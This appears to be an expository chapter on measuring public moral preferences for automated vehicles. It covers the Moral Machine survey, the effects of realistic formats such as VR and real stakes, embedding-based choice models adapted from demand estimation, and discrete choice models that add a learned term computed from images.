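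Survey design can reduce the number of attributes people ignore. In *Effect of Level Overlap and Color Coding on Attribute Non-Attendance*, Jonker, Donkers and colleagues tested a survey with five attributes. Either holding some attributes equal across the options or colour coding the levels led people to pay attention to three of the five. Doing both raised this to four, so people typically still ignored one.

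### The Moral Machine

The largest attempt to overcome the counting problem relied on a very large number of respondents. In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) argued that combining a dozen moral preferences gives millions of possible scenarios, too many for any conventional survey. In June 2016 they launched their survey as an online game, eventually in ten languages, and it spread widely enough for them to collect 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

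Each dilemma showed a driverless car whose brakes had failed. The car could stay on course or swerve, and either choice would kill a group of one to five characters. Players clicked on the outcome they preferred. The experiment covered nine factors:

- humans or pets
- more or fewer lives
- young or old
- women or men
- fit or less fit people
- higher or lower social status
- pedestrians or passengers
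- people crossing legally or illegally
- staying on course or swerving

A computer randomly assembled 13 dilemmas for each session, two for each of the first six factors and one that was entirely random. In a dilemma about age, for example, the program matched each younger character with an older one of the same sex. It then set the last three factors at random, within limits that kept the scene believable. For instance, passengers couldn't cross on a red light.

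Players most strongly preferred to spare humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The age effect was 49 percentage points, so they spared the younger group in roughly three dilemmas out of four. Their preference for staying on course was only 6 points. Because the sample was so large, the standard error of the age effect was just 0.08 points.

The volume also allowed comparisons between countries and between kinds of respondents that a university survey of 87 people could not have supported. Awad and colleagues grouped 130 countries by their nine effects and found three broad clusters, which they labelled Western, Eastern and Southern. The preference for the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster, which includes Japan and Saudi Arabia, and stronger in the Southern one, which includes Latin America. Among the 492,921 players who answered questions about themselves,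 traits such as gender, income and religiosity made little difference to the nine effects, and none reversed a preference.

Still, the players had chosen to take part, and adding more self-selected players wouldn't have made the sample representative. Awad and colleagues warn policymakers not to treat the results as the final word on what societies want.

The scenes were also less varied than you would expect from their number. Awad and colleagues calculate that the rules allowed about 26 million dilemmas, not counting the entirely random ones. But every dilemma drew its characters from the same 20, and most of the 26 million come from the many ways to fill two groups of different sizes. Without the last three factors, there are 1,168,629 distinct scenes about the number of lives and only 461 about age.

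The Moral Machine was in effect a partial-profile design. Each dilemma, apart from the random ones, tested one of the first six factors together with the last three. Dilemmas about age always had the same number of characters on each side, and dilemmas about numbers put the same characters on both sides and then added more to one. Only the random dilemma in each session could set one child against three elderly people, which is the kind of trade-off a vehicle's goal function would need.

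The published effects are also averages over the mix of scenes that the program produced. If the preference for the young depends on who is crossing illegally, the average could change on a real road, where the mix is different. Awad and colleagues reweighted their data because the program had shown scenes without crossing signals more often than other scenes, and they acknowledge that the original mix did not reflect reality.

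The largest gaps concern attributes that never varied. Every outcome was a certain death, so the data contain nothing about injuries or about a 10% risk of killing someone. It was also always certain who was a child and who was an adult. Awad and colleagues call these assumptions technologically unrealistic but necessary to keep the project manageable. Other researchers have since fitted neural networks to the decisions and rebuilt the scenes as images, but their work uses the same 20 characters. None of the characters is a cyclist, so another 40 million decisions would still not have produced a weight for cyclists.

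## Whether realistic scenarios change people's choices

Adding respondents also doesn't show whether people would make the same choices if they saw a crash instead of reading about it. A study's external validity is the extent to which its findings hold outside its own conditions. Goal function weights estimated from a table of six attributes may not describe what people want on a street full of detail, and a better statistical model of the same answers wouldn't fix that.

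Realistic detail can change people's choices in three ways. It can add considerations, as when a video of a car crossing a solid line shows whether the oncoming lane is empty. It can change how people perceive a stated attribute, since "minor injury" may suggest a bruise when they read it in a table and something much worse when they watch a car hit a cyclist. It can also change how much weight people give each attribute. They might understand the facts the same way in both formats and still treat an injury as being as bad as two solid-line crossings in the table and four in the video.

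Researchers need to add an attribute if a consideration is missing, and describe a level more clearly if people misperceive it. But if people's weights change, researchers have to decide which set of weights a vehicle should use, and they can't settle that by collecting more data.

### Drawings and animations

Gros, Kester and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Attribute Elicitation for Automated Vehicles*, showed 103 students black-and-white schematic drawings of traffic scenes and 101 others full-colour 3D animations of the same scenes. The scenes covered 11 situations, each in an everyday and a life-or-death version. Both groups also read a short description, so the study can't compare pictures with text alone. For each scene, participants rated the relevance of ten attributes from 1 to 5. They didn't choose between actions, so the ratings can't be turned into weights.

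The table gives the average ratings for six of the attributes, with the drawings first and the animations second.

| Attribute | Everyday scenes | Life-or-death scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | 3.58, 3.77 | 4.54, 4.63 |
| Psychological harm | 2.82, 3.12 | 3.70, 3.69 |
| Responsibility of the pedestrian | 2.92, 3.23 | 3.12, 3.55 |
| Legality | 3.08, 3.15 | 2.46, 2.83 |
| Fair innings | 2.63, 2.52 | 3.11, 3.01 |
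| Damage to the car | 3.81, 3.11 | 2.01, 2.34 |

Gros and colleagues give no standardised effect sizes, but most of these differences are small. Only three in the table were statistically significant: those for physical harm and damage to the car in everyday scenes, and for responsibility in life-or-death scenes. The largest change came in the everyday scene about damage to the car. People who saw the drawing rated damage to the car as more relevant than physical harm (3.81 against 2.66), while people who saw the animation put physical harm first (3.38 against 3.11).

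The animations may have made the scenes look more dangerous without changing people's weights. Participants judged 60% of the everyday scenes non-critical when they saw drawings, but only 50% when they saw animations. New considerations seem to have played little part, because the same number of people in each group, eight, suggested a relevant new attribute.

Gros and colleagues conclude that animations lead to more utilitarian judgments, which aim at the least overall harm. The summary of Gros's dissertation reports that immersive formats promote "outcome-oriented reasoning". The higher rating for physical harm fits this, but the rating for the pedestrian's responsibility rose more, and responsibility is about blame rather than outcomes. The researchers also studied the two groups about a year apart and did not assign people to formats at random, so differences between the groups may explain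 some of the results.

### Virtual reality

Experiments in virtual reality (VR) have found much larger shifts, mostly with versions of the trolley problem. In the footbridge version, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and the only way to stop it is to push a large person off a bridge into its path. In *Virtual Morality*, Francis, Howard and colleagues (2016) gave 20 people a written description of this scenario and had 20 others face it in VR, using a headset and a joystick. Of those who read the description, 20% called pushing acceptable and 10% said they would do it, while 70% of those in VR pushed. In the paper's second study, the rates for pushing were 10% on paper and 63% in VR.

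VR participants may just have answered more erratically. They had ten seconds to act, the same time readers had to answer each question, but in VR a voice suggested pushing and the people on the tracks shouted for help. *Physical Presence during Moral Action in Immersive Virtual Reality* also compared paper with VR, and some of its VR participants gave error or impulse as their reason, while nobody did on paper. But in a logit model, extra noise only moves shares towards 50%, so it can't raise them from 10% to well above half. Across the two studies by Francis and colleagues, 33 of the 50 VR participants pushed, which is more than coin-flipping would normally produce, so noise is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

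*Moral dilemmas in virtual reality* (2025), a review of 29 papers, finds a general trend towards harming fewer people in VR. In one experiment it covers, Patil and colleagues gave the same 40 people dilemmas in text and in VR, and the share of utilitarian choices rose from 76% in text to 95% in VR. More random choices would have pulled that share down towards 50%. In a footbridge study by Maćkiewicz and colleagues, the share who pushed one person to save five rose from 18% to 53%, which more random choices could almost explain. They also tested a popular explanation of the trend, that VR makes the victims harder to ignore, but making the harm to the five people more visible and audible didn't change people's choices.

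Other results don't fit the trend. According to the review, Liu and colleagues found fewer utilitarian choices in VR than in text for the footbridge dilemma. In a driving simulator, Samuel and colleagues gave people two seconds to steer, and only 43% hit one pedestrian instead of five. But even when drivers could avoid hitting anyone, only 62.5% did, so many probably ran out of time. Realism can also increase hostility. Niforatos and Vourvopoulos (2020) found more utilitarian choices in VR but also stronger biases. In their scenario about interrogating a terrorist who was plotting another attack, VR participants chose physical torture far more often.

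The study closest to a vehicle's choices is *How does the method change what we measure?* (Sütfeld, Ehinger and colleagues, 2019). It compared six ways of presenting traffic dilemmas, varying how abstract the scenes were, whether people used VR and how much time they had. People's decisions stayed much the same across formats, including their preference for sparing the young. This may be because steering towards one of two people is a fairly remote act in either format, whereas pushing somebody off a bridge feels very different from reading about it.

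### Real consequences

Nobody gets hurt in VR, so a few researchers have built dilemmas with real stakes. In *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018) told 192 students that a painful shock was about to hit a cage of five mice, and that pressing a button would redirect it to a single mouse. The shocks were fake, and on average the students thought there was about an even chance that no mouse would be shocked. The button was pressed by 84% of these students, compared with 66% of 83 others who only read about the situation. Most people pressed it in both versions, so a system that followed the majority would have acted the same way on either set of answers, whereas in the footbridge studies its action would have depended on which set it used.

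In *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, Colman, Gold and Pulford (2019) used a real dilemma about meals for an orphanage and reported the opposite result. They warned against generalising from pain to other harms. A goal function has to cover several kinds of harm, and realism may not shift people's choices in the same direction for all of them.

The mouse experiment also tested whether written answers predict what a person will do. Students who favoured utilitarian choices in ten written dilemmas were more likely to press the hypothetical button, with an odds ratio of 2.14, where 1 means no link. For the real button the ratio was 1.35, too weak to distinguish from no link. Bostyn and Roets (2019), in *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?*, replied to critics that the real-life test had at least a 97% chance of detecting a link as strong as the one found for the hypothetical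 button. But the published test statistics imply that the difference between the two log odds ratios is smaller than its standard error. The experiment therefore doesn't show that written answers predict real behaviour less well than they predict hypothetical behaviour.

Later experiments did find a link between hypothetical and real choices. In *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*, Dickinson (2026) recruited 301 people who had answered life-or-death trolley questions four to five years earlier and gave them trolley dilemmas that put other participants' $1 bonuses at risk. Those who had made utilitarian choices in the earlier questions were more likely to make them again with real money, although the stakes were low.

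In *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality*, Bostyn describes a trolley problem in which participants could redirect a real, safe but painful shock from two volunteers to one. Participants' earlier written answers predicted their choices only modestly. After watching the shocks, participants faced the same decision again, and many reversed their choice. Some wanted to share the pain fairly, and others thought that the two at least had each other. A survey of one-off choices has no attribute for who suffered last time. This could matter for vehicles, because a fleet would apply the same weights repeatedly, and the harm might keep falling on the same kind of person.

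A single list of weights depends more on averages across people than on whether each person is consistent. A mixed logit would be more vulnerable to error if individuals change their minds once the consequences are real.

### Whether dilemmas ask about the wrong thing

Some critics think that making the crashes more vivid misses the point, because drivers almost never choose whom to kill. Julian De Freitas and colleagues, among others, object that ordinary driving involves small risks and defaults. For example, a vehicle must constantly decide how much room to leave a cyclist.

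Gros and colleagues partly agree. They included everyday scenes in their earlier study of 100 students because life-or-death situations are exceptions. The students rated four attributes significantly differently in everyday and life-or-death scenes: physical harm, psychological harm, legality and damage to the car. Researchers at North Carolina State University have gone further and designed an experiment around more realistic moral challenges in traffic, as James (2023) reports in *NCSU researchers ditch ‘trolley problem’ to help autonomous vehicles make moral decisions*. *Goodness behind a wheel* also objects to the written format itself, because readers fill in missing details from their own background and culture, so two people may be judging different situations.

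Defenders of dilemmas reply that they work like laboratory experiments, which isolate a few considerations by removing everything else. Physicists can drop a feather in a vacuum to measure gravity without air resistance, although feathers normally fall through air. In a commentary on the mouse experiment, Bialek (2019) rejects the view that hypothetical dilemmas reveal little about real decisions. Dickinson grants that trolley problems lack realism but points out that doctors face similar trade-offs when they decide whom to treat first.

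An experiment in a vacuum helps to predict how an object falls through air because gravity pulls just as hard in both. Similarly, the weight people give a consideration in a dilemma is useful on the road only if it stays the same when the other considerations are added back.

Critics would therefore need to estimate weights from both dilemmas and everyday scenes, using comparable respondents, and find that the ratios between weights differ enough to change what a vehicle does. Showing that dilemmas are rare or that relevance ratings differ isn't enough. An attribute can seem less relevant in a scene simply because less of it is at stake there.

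Defenders of dilemmas would have to show that weights estimated from dilemmas predict choices in new everyday scenes nearly as well as weights estimated from everyday scenes. The predictions would also have to hold when harm is unlikely rather than certain, as it usually is for a moving vehicle. Sütfeld and colleagues compared different ways of presenting dilemmas, so their results don't settle this. The six-attribute study has separate critical and non-critical weights, but it doesn't settle this either, because the critical weights were estimated from too few tasks.

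### What realism costs

Realistic scenarios bring back variation that the design was meant to remove. A table leaves out a pedestrian's clothes, face and walking speed, but an animator has to choose them, and respondents may react to any of them. If the person who dashes into the road always wears a dark hood, the weight on responsibility will partly reflect respondents' attitudes to hoods. The Utrecht animations differed from the drawings in movement, colour, depth and background, and Gros and colleagues acknowledge that they can't say which of these changed the ratings.

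Designers can regain some control by varying such details at random, so that they don't coincide with any one attribute, but this takes many more scenes.

A fairer test of format would randomly assign people to see the same choice tasks as text or as animation. If respondents are split equally, the estimated difference between the two groups' weights has about twice the standard error of a single weight estimated with everyone in one group. Offsetting this takes four times as many people, so the six-attribute study would have needed about 356 people instead of 89.

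Artur Domurat, a psychologist at the University of Silesia, suggests that immersion is worthwhile when a person's viewpoint, emotions or social context are part of the decision being studied, and that standard tasks are enough otherwise. When a study is meant to inform a goal function, viewpoint is a reason to avoid headsets. Gros and colleagues chose animations over VR because they wanted people to judge as observers, not as the driver or the pedestrian.

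It is harder to decide whether emotion should affect the weights. A designer who wants the public's considered judgment may prefer to exclude the shock of watching a crash. Another may think that a table makes a severe injury seem milder than it is, and that people who have seen such an injury can better judge how much it should count.

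## Embeddings used in place of attributes

An animator drawing a junction chooses hundreds of details, and a table of six attributes records almost none of them. An embedding represents the whole scene, even if no one has decided which details matter. If a logit model can use the embedding's numbers in place of attributes, no one has to write a list of attributes.

Economists have taken this idea furthest, in studies of shopping. Buyers often care about attributes that no data provider records. The economist Jerry Hausman once remarked that a model of French champagne choices would have to measure the bubbles. *Demand Estimation with Text and Image Data* (Compiani, Morozov and Seiler, 2025) replaces the attributes with numbers computed from product photographs, titles, descriptions and customer reviews. The paper has since been published in the RAND Journal of Economics.

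### From a review to a weight

They start by turning each photograph or text into a list of numbers. For images, they use networks that others have already trained to sort photographs into categories such as "cup" and "sofa". They remove the final layer, which names the category, and keep the numbers that feed into it. For text, they try two methods that count words and two pretrained neural networks that produce similar lists for sentences with similar meanings.

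These lists are too long for a mixed logit. One of the image networks produces 512 numbers, and estimating a separate distribution of weights for each would take far too much computation. Principal component analysis shortens the list. It finds the direction along which the products differ most, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for as much of the remaining difference as possible, and so on. A product's position along one of these directions is a principal component. Compiani and colleagues run the analysis within a single category, so the components for books describe only how books differ from each other.

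The components then go into the utility where attributes would normally go:

V of book j for person i = constant for book j + price weight × price + (person i's weight 1 × component 1 of book j) + …

The weights on the components vary from person to person around an average of zero. This variation determines which products the model treats as close substitutes. Suppose three books have the same constant and price, but two are self-help books, with a component of −1, and one is a mystery, with +1. Half of readers have a weight of −1 on the component and half have +1. About 29% of readers will choose each self-help book. If one of them sells out, a plain logit fitted to those shares predicts that 40% of its buyers will switch to the other self-help book. The mixed logit predicts 74%, because someone who chose a self-help book probably has a weight of −1.

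Compiani and colleagues use the Akaike information criterion (AIC) to decide which components get a varying weight. The AIC equals twice the number of estimated parameters minus twice the logarithm of the likelihood. Lower values are better, and each extra parameter adds a penalty. They try price and the first six components one at a time, then in pairs, then in threes, and stop when the AIC no longer falls. They repeat the search for every combination of material and network and keep the best result. The search can skip components because the biggest differences among the texts may not matter to buyers. For book covers, it picked price and the first and sixth components.

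### Ten books and 9,265 readers

Researchers can't normally observe a buyer's second choice, so Compiani and colleagues ran an experiment to record it. In June 2024 they recruited 10,775 people online and kept 9,265 after excluding those who failed comprehension questions, rushed or didn't finish. Each person chose one of ten bestsellers: four mysteries, three fantasy novels and three self-help books. The page showed the cover, author, genre, year, length, plot description and five reviews, with prices and order set at random. Each person then chose again from the other nine books.

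The researchers fitted their models only to people's first choices, then used the models to predict their second choices. For each of the 90 ordered pairs of books, they compared the predicted share of people moving from one to the other with the actual share. A mixed logit with named attributes had 11.7% less prediction error than a plain logit. With embeddings, the reduction was 23% for reviews, 17% for plot descriptions, 7% for covers and 4.3% for titles.

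Adding the named attributes to the review model did not improve it further, because the estimated spread of the extra weights was zero. Compiani and colleagues take this to mean that the reviews already contained the information. But there were only ten books, and two components that separate ten books well leave little for a third variable to explain. The named attributes were also limited to genre, year and length. We can therefore infer little from this result about whether "severe injury" would be redundant next to an embedding of a street.

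The table shows, for two books, the share of people who moved from one book to another. The review model did well on one of the two, and every model failed on the other.

| First choice, then second choice | Observed | Plain logit | Named attributes | Reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Dopamine Detox*, then *Don't Believe Everything You Think* | 35.3% | 14.3% | 22.0% | 26.6% |
| *Dopamine Detox*, then *The Art of Letting Go* | 24.9% | 10.6% | 14.2% | 16.9% |
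| *The Ashes & The Star Cursed King*, then *The Serpent & The Wings of Night* | 27.5% | 8.2% | 12.3% | 10.4% |
| *The Ashes & The Star Cursed King*, then *Please Tell Me* | 8.0% | 15.9% | 18.4% | 17.6% |

Readers of *Dopamine Detox*, a self-help book, mostly moved to two other self-help books. *The Ashes & The Star Cursed King* is a fantasy novel in the same series as *The Serpent & The Wings of Night*, but all three models predicted that its readers would most often turn to *Please Tell Me*, a mystery.

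The review components put the two novels from the series close together, so the embedding wasn't the problem here. Compiani and colleagues attribute the problem to the first choices, which varied too little to reveal the substitutes for some books. *The Ashes & The Star Cursed King* also seems to have been the least popular of the ten, so few first choices gave information about it. Even when an embedding shows that two scenes are alike, people's choices are needed to learn how much the likeness matters to them, and there is little choice data for rare scenes.

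The method was also applied to Amazon purchases in 40 product categories, and text or images improved the AIC in every one. The data didn't include second choices, so the predicted substitution couldn't be checked. Reviews worked best for shirts and images for Xbox games, which couldn't have been guessed in advance.

### Why a single weight has no fixed meaning

Suppose an embedding has two numbers. Staying in lane is (2, 1), crossing the solid line is (1, 0), and the weights are (−0.6, 0). The utilities are then −1.2 and −0.6, as in the earlier example, and the second number appears irrelevant.

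Now rotate the embeddings with the matrix

R = [0.6, 0.8; −0.8, 0.6]

where the semicolon separates the two rows. Staying becomes (2, −1) and crossing becomes (0.6, −0.8). Rotating the weights in the same way gives (−0.36, 0.48). The utility of staying is −0.36 × 2 + 0.48 × (−1) = −1.2, and the utility of crossing is −0.36 × 0.6 + 0.48 × (−0.8) = −0.6. Nothing about the predictions has changed, but the second number now has the larger weight.

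The same holds for embeddings of any length. Write the utility as u = w'e, which means multiplying each weight in w by the matching number in e and adding up the results. A rotation has the property that R'R is the identity matrix, which leaves every list unchanged, so

(Rw)'(Re) = w'R'Re = w'e

Both versions give every choice the same probability, so no amount of data can distinguish them. The size and sign of a weight on the 212th number therefore mean nothing by themselves.

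One could rotate injury and legality in the same way, but a survey designer has defined those columns, which is a reason to prefer the unrotated version. That reason doesn't apply to the 212th number in an embedding, because nobody has defined it.

Principal components fix the axes, apart from their signs, but the axes depend on the collection of items. Among the ten books, the first review component separates self-help from fiction and the second separates fantasy from mysteries. Adding ten cookbooks would probably turn the axes and change what "component 1" refers to. The choice of axes can also affect predictions in a mixed logit. Compiani and colleagues assume that people's weights on different components vary independently, but weights that are independent on one set of axes are generally correlated on another.

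This makes the model harder to correct. When a model uses named attributes, a regulator who objects to fair innings can point to its row in the table of weights. In an embedding, a pedestrian's age is probably spread over many numbers and mixed with school bags and walking sticks, so there is no row to delete. The regulator can still test the model from outside by giving it two descriptions that differ only in the pedestrian's age and comparing the scores. Rotating the embedding doesn't change the difference in utility between them. Compiani and colleagues recommend their method for cases where the extracted attributes don't need to be interpretable, and other researchers have tried to learn dimensions that people can name.

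### When the scene itself changes

Compiani and colleagues describe the relationship between embeddings and choices as correlational. Their model assumes only that covers and reviews correlate with whatever readers care about, not that readers look at them. This is enough to predict what happens when a price changes, two publishers merge or a book goes out of print, because the embeddings stay the same. They warn against using the method where the embeddings would change, for instance if a merger led firms to redesign their products. Even a price cut can change the embeddings if reviewers write comments like "great quality for the price", because the new reviews would differ from the old ones.

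A vehicle always chooses between ways of changing the scene it is in. Suppose severe injuries in the training images mostly happen on wet roads. The model may then learn to give wet roads a low score, and it will predict people's choices well as long as wet roads and severe injuries occur together. But a vehicle deciding whether to brake or swerve is on the same wet road either way, so the wetness cancels out of the comparison, and the model has learned little about the injury.

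*From Unstructured Data to Demand Counterfactuals* (Christensen and Compiani, 2026) shows that imperfect proxies for the real attributes bias counterfactual demand predictions even for ordinary shopping, and offers a correction.

### The missing constant

The book model also has a constant for each book, which doesn't carry over to vehicles. A book's components never change during the experiment, so its constant absorbs their average effect on its utility, which is why the weights on the components average zero. The model estimates the popularity of *Please Tell Me* from how many people chose it, without using its reviews.

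The model has no constant for a street scene that no respondent has seen. If we set the missing constant to zero, the model can describe how people might disagree about the scene, but not which action they prefer on the whole. For every person whose weights favour braking, it assumes another whose weights favour swerving just as strongly, so it gives each action a probability of exactly 50%, whatever the embeddings contain.

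The 23% improvement is limited evidence about ethics because it measures how well embeddings predict substitution. A vehicle that simply takes the action with the highest average utility doesn't need to predict substitution. In the book model, average utility came almost entirely from the constants.

Researchers can avoid this problem by estimating the constants first and then regressing them on the components, so that they can predict a new scene's constant from its embedding. Compiani and colleagues suggest a similar second step to deal with prices that respond to demand. But ten books give only ten constants, which is too few to estimate average weights on six components with any confidence. A version about ethical choices would need data on hundreds of scenes.

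The other way is to drop the separate constants and estimate average weights on the embedding directly. Chatbot developers already do this on a large scale. A reward model, which scores a chatbot's answers during training, learns from people's choices between pairs of answers. In *Reviving The Classics*, Shen, Sun and Ton (2025) write its last layer as a logit on the difference between the two answers' embeddings, with no constant because it would cancel out. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) uses the same set-up, fitting a single linear layer to embeddings from a fixed language model.

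This gives every new scene a score, but it needs a lot of data. The 30 tasks in the six-attribute vehicle study could determine at most 30 weights, and text embeddings commonly have at least several hundred numbers. Researchers would have to collect many more comparisons, shorten the embedding or shrink the weights heavily towards zero.

Better design also helps with embeddings. Shen and colleagues used the D-optimal criterion, the one behind D-efficient surveys, to decide which pairs of answers people should compare. It favours pairs whose embeddings differ a lot and whose outcome is uncertain. They tested eight ways of choosing pairs on two datasets and three language models, and the classical design methods were among the best and most stable. But a designer who works with embeddings can only select from existing texts. A survey designer can raise the injury from minor to severe and leave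 every other attribute unchanged, but there is no equivalent way to change a single number in an embedding.

### How direct scores do on new texts

Freire, Tan and colleagues (2024) ran an early test on material close to ethics in *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in Language Model Embeddings*. They used pairs of short descriptions that crowdworkers had ranked by pleasantness, such as eating a sour apple and eating a laundry pod. They embedded the descriptions, reduced the embeddings to principal components and fitted a logistic model with no constant for each description. The model picked the more pleasant description in 73.9% of new pairs using one component and in 81.8% using 300. Other researchers had reached 88% by prompting GPT-4 directly.

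Those test pairs came from the same collection as the training pairs, and the crowdworkers had removed cases of substantial disagreement. Judging pleasantness is also easier than judging what a vehicle should do, because two people can agree that being hit by a car is unpleasant but disagree about who should be at risk.

In *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries*, Marantz and Plonsky (2025) used real choices from 1,000 pairs of gambles described in words, without numbers. About 31 people chose between the gambles in each pair. Marantz and Plonsky used the difference between the two options' embeddings to predict the share of people who would choose the first option. On 100 held-out pairs, a linear model had a mean squared error of 0.0159 and a small neural network had 0.0138. GPT-4o, which they fine-tuned on the same task and on numerical gambles, had an error of 0.0110.

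The embeddings did better than the gap suggests. With 31 people per pair, chance alone can add as much as 0.008 to the error, so no model could have come close to zero. Most of GPT-4o's advantage came from lopsided pairs, where more than 80% of people made the same choice. Its error on those pairs was 0.0066, about half that of the embeddings. The two did equally well on the other pairs. A goal function most needs to get the lopsided pairs right, because the public agrees on them.

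The held-out pairs were not very new, though. A language model wrote all the descriptions, and one method had it write sentences for a set of labels, such as "can yield a negative payoff", and reused them for every gamble with those labels. Some test sentences may therefore have closely matched training sentences.

Text did much worse in a study of dilemmas from people's own lives. In *Computational analysis of 100 K choice dilemmas*, Bhatia, van Baal and colleagues (2025) asked 300 people to rate their preferences in eight dilemmas from an online advice forum, all of which set family closeness against financial prudence. A weighted sum of named attributes, extracted with a language model's help, explained 24% of the variation in each person's ratings. A model based on the unstructured text explained 14%, and so did one based on randomly generated attributes. With only eight ratings per person,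 even random attributes appear to explain some of the variation, so the text contributed nothing measurable. A second experiment, on dilemmas about marriage and money, gave nearly the same result.

The amount of data may explain much of the difference between the two studies. Marantz and Plonsky fitted one set of weights to 900 pairs of gambles, while Bhatia and colleagues fitted separate weights for each person to eight ratings. Named attributes fix in advance which differences between texts a model uses, whereas an embedding model has to learn this from the choices. But named attributes help only if they are the right ones. When Marantz and Plonsky had a language model extract features from the gambles, based on a psychological theory of numerical lotteries, the resulting model had by far the largest error of their main approaches (0.0395).

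None of these studies fitted a utility to one kind of moral situation and tested it on another. The nearest evidence comes from a simpler task, detecting whether a text has moral content. *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models* (2025) reports how often a model scores a random moral text above a random non-moral one. A network fine-tuned on the same kind of text did so 86% of the time, compared with 80% for one fine-tuned on other kinds of text. For texts about authority, the rate fell from 87% to 78%. *Less Is Moral* (2026) found generally moderate drops in performance with a different model, and larger drops on short or socially ambiguous texts.

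Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, looked for directions inside language models that correspond to moral themes such as care and loyalty. One set of directions came from sentences about a single theme, and another from short dilemmas in which two themes conflict. For each pair of themes, the two single-theme directions partly explained the dilemma direction, but most of the dilemma direction was specific to the conflict. Weights learned from scenes with one moral consideration may therefore carry over only partly to scenes where two considerations conflict. The experiment separated moral texts from neutral ones, whereas a vehicle has to compare two actions that both involve moral considerations.

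Small changes in wording may be a harder problem. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025), people gave an average moral rating of 3.32 to helping a man in a wheelchair cross a busy intersection. When the wording changed to taking him "into" the intersection, their rating fell to 1.76, while GPT-4o-mini's fell only from 3.76 to 3.60. The experiment tested a language model's answers, not a utility built on embeddings, but embeddings could easily have the same weakness. Two nearly identical sentences tend to get nearly identical embeddings, and a weighted sum can separate them only if it puts large weights on the dimensions where they differ. The shortage of data makes it necessary to shrink the weights towards zero, which makes that separation harder.

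A useful test for vehicles would hold out whole kinds of situation, such as every scene with a cyclist, instead of a random tenth of the scenes. It would also include pairs of scenes that look almost the same but differ in who gets hurt.

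## Named attributes plus a learned term for images

An embedding has no row for injury that a regulator could change, and a table leaves out most of the scene. Some choice modellers therefore keep the table and add a learned term computed from the image:

U = (weights × named attributes) + (network output from the image) + error

If the learned term captures only what the named attributes leave out, the same model gives a researcher interpretable weights and better predictions. In a direct test on moral dilemmas, however, the learned term also changed the weights on the named attributes.

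### Training both parts together

Sifringer, Lurkin and Alahi (2018) called this form the Learning Multinomial Logit in *Enhancing Discrete Choice Models with Representation Learning*. Researchers who write utility as a weighted sum have to guess how each attribute affects it, and a wrong guess biases the weights. Sifringer and colleagues wanted researchers to specify by hand the part they understand and let a network learn the rest.

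The two parts fit together easily because a logit is a simple neural network. Its single layer computes the weighted sum, and it turns utilities into probabilities with the same formula that image classifiers use in their last step. Minimising a classifier's usual measure of error is also equivalent to maximising the likelihood. Software can therefore fit the attribute weights and the network together, using the same choices.

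An attribute's full effect on utility is its effect through its weight plus any effect it has through the network. If travel time enters both parts, its weight reflects only part of its effect. The Learning Multinomial Logit therefore keeps attributes in the weighted sum out of the network. This is easy when the inputs are columns in a table, but a photograph has no columns to separate and may show the same injury that the table lists.

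### Choosing a neighbourhood

van Cranenburgh and Garrido-Valenzuela (2025), in *Computer vision-enriched discrete choice models, with an application to residential location choice*, asked 800 people in the Netherlands to imagine having to move house. Each person made 15 choices between two neighbourhoods. The survey described each one by the change in monthly housing cost, the change in commuting time and a photograph of the street outside the window.

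A vision network pretrained on 1.2 million labelled images turned each photograph into 1,000 numbers. The learned term was a weighted sum of those numbers. Training adjusted the network's 86 million internal weights along with the weights on cost and time.

The researchers then tested the model on 1,948 choices between photographs it had not been trained on. It predicted 69.7% of them, compared with 69.0% for a logit that ignored the images. This understates the improvement, because a hit rate records only which option the model puts ahead and not by how much. The log-likelihood rose from −1,194 to −1,137. (They also report that a likelihood-ratio test favours the image model, but their published figures give a statistic of 414, and the threshold for 1,000 extra weights is about 1,075. The held-out choices are better evidence.)

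The photographs with the highest learned terms show trees, water and detached houses. Those with the lowest show cramped, grey streets with parked cars and overhead wires. The best 20 and the worst 20 differ by 2.7 units of utility on average. This is equivalent to €632 a month, based on the weight on housing cost, although the named weights can't explain the learned term itself.

Adding the images hardly changed the ratio between the weights on cost and time. Saving an hour on each commuting trip was worth €217 a month without the images and €228 with them. Van Cranenburgh and Garrido-Valenzuela attribute this to drawing the photographs at random, so that a leafy street was no more likely than any other to come with a high cost or a long commute.

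Their model also included the month each photograph was taken, a named attribute that the images do show. June photographs scored 0.17 higher than December ones in a model without the images, but 0.12 lower after the researchers added the learned term. This happened because leaves and bare trees already show the season, so the learned term captures part of the month's effect and the month's weight can't be interpreted on its own.

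### Cycling and walking routes

Researchers can also turn a photograph into named attributes. Segmentation software labels every pixel as tree, road, building and so on, and the share of pixels with each label becomes an ordinary attribute with its own weight. *Modeling E-Bike Route Choice in Washington, DC* (2026) processed 54,601 street images this way, and *How Infrastructure and Streetscape Shape E-Scooter Route Choice* (2026) used the same method for e-scooters. Two Dutch studies compared named street attributes with a learned term.

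In *Understanding cycling route choice behaviour through street-level images*, Terra, Garrido-Valenzuela and colleagues (2024) asked 753 people to choose between cycling routes that differed in travel time, traffic lights and the photograph shown. They compared the learned term with 13 named attributes of the street, such as trees, water and a separate cycle lane, taken mostly from public databases. In *A Computer Vision–Enriched Discrete Choice Model for Pedestrian Route Choice Preferences*, Kastelein (2026) asked 193 people, mostly young adults, to choose between walking routes that differed in travel time and the photograph shown. Kastelein compared the learned term with five pixel shares.

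The table shows the probability each model typically assigned to the option people chose, calculated from the published results on held-out choices. Random guessing would score 50%.

| Choices between | Street left out | Named street attributes | Learned term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbourhoods | 54.2% | not tested | 55.7% |
| Cycling routes | 51.3% | 53.3% | 53.6% |
| Walking routes | 52.5% | 55.0% | 57.2% |

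For cycling, 13 readable attributes did almost as well as a network with 86 million weights. The learned term had a clearer lead for walking. The hit rate there was 63.1% with travel time alone, 68.0% with pixel shares and 71.9% with the learned term, though the difference between the last two is only 18 of 463 choices.

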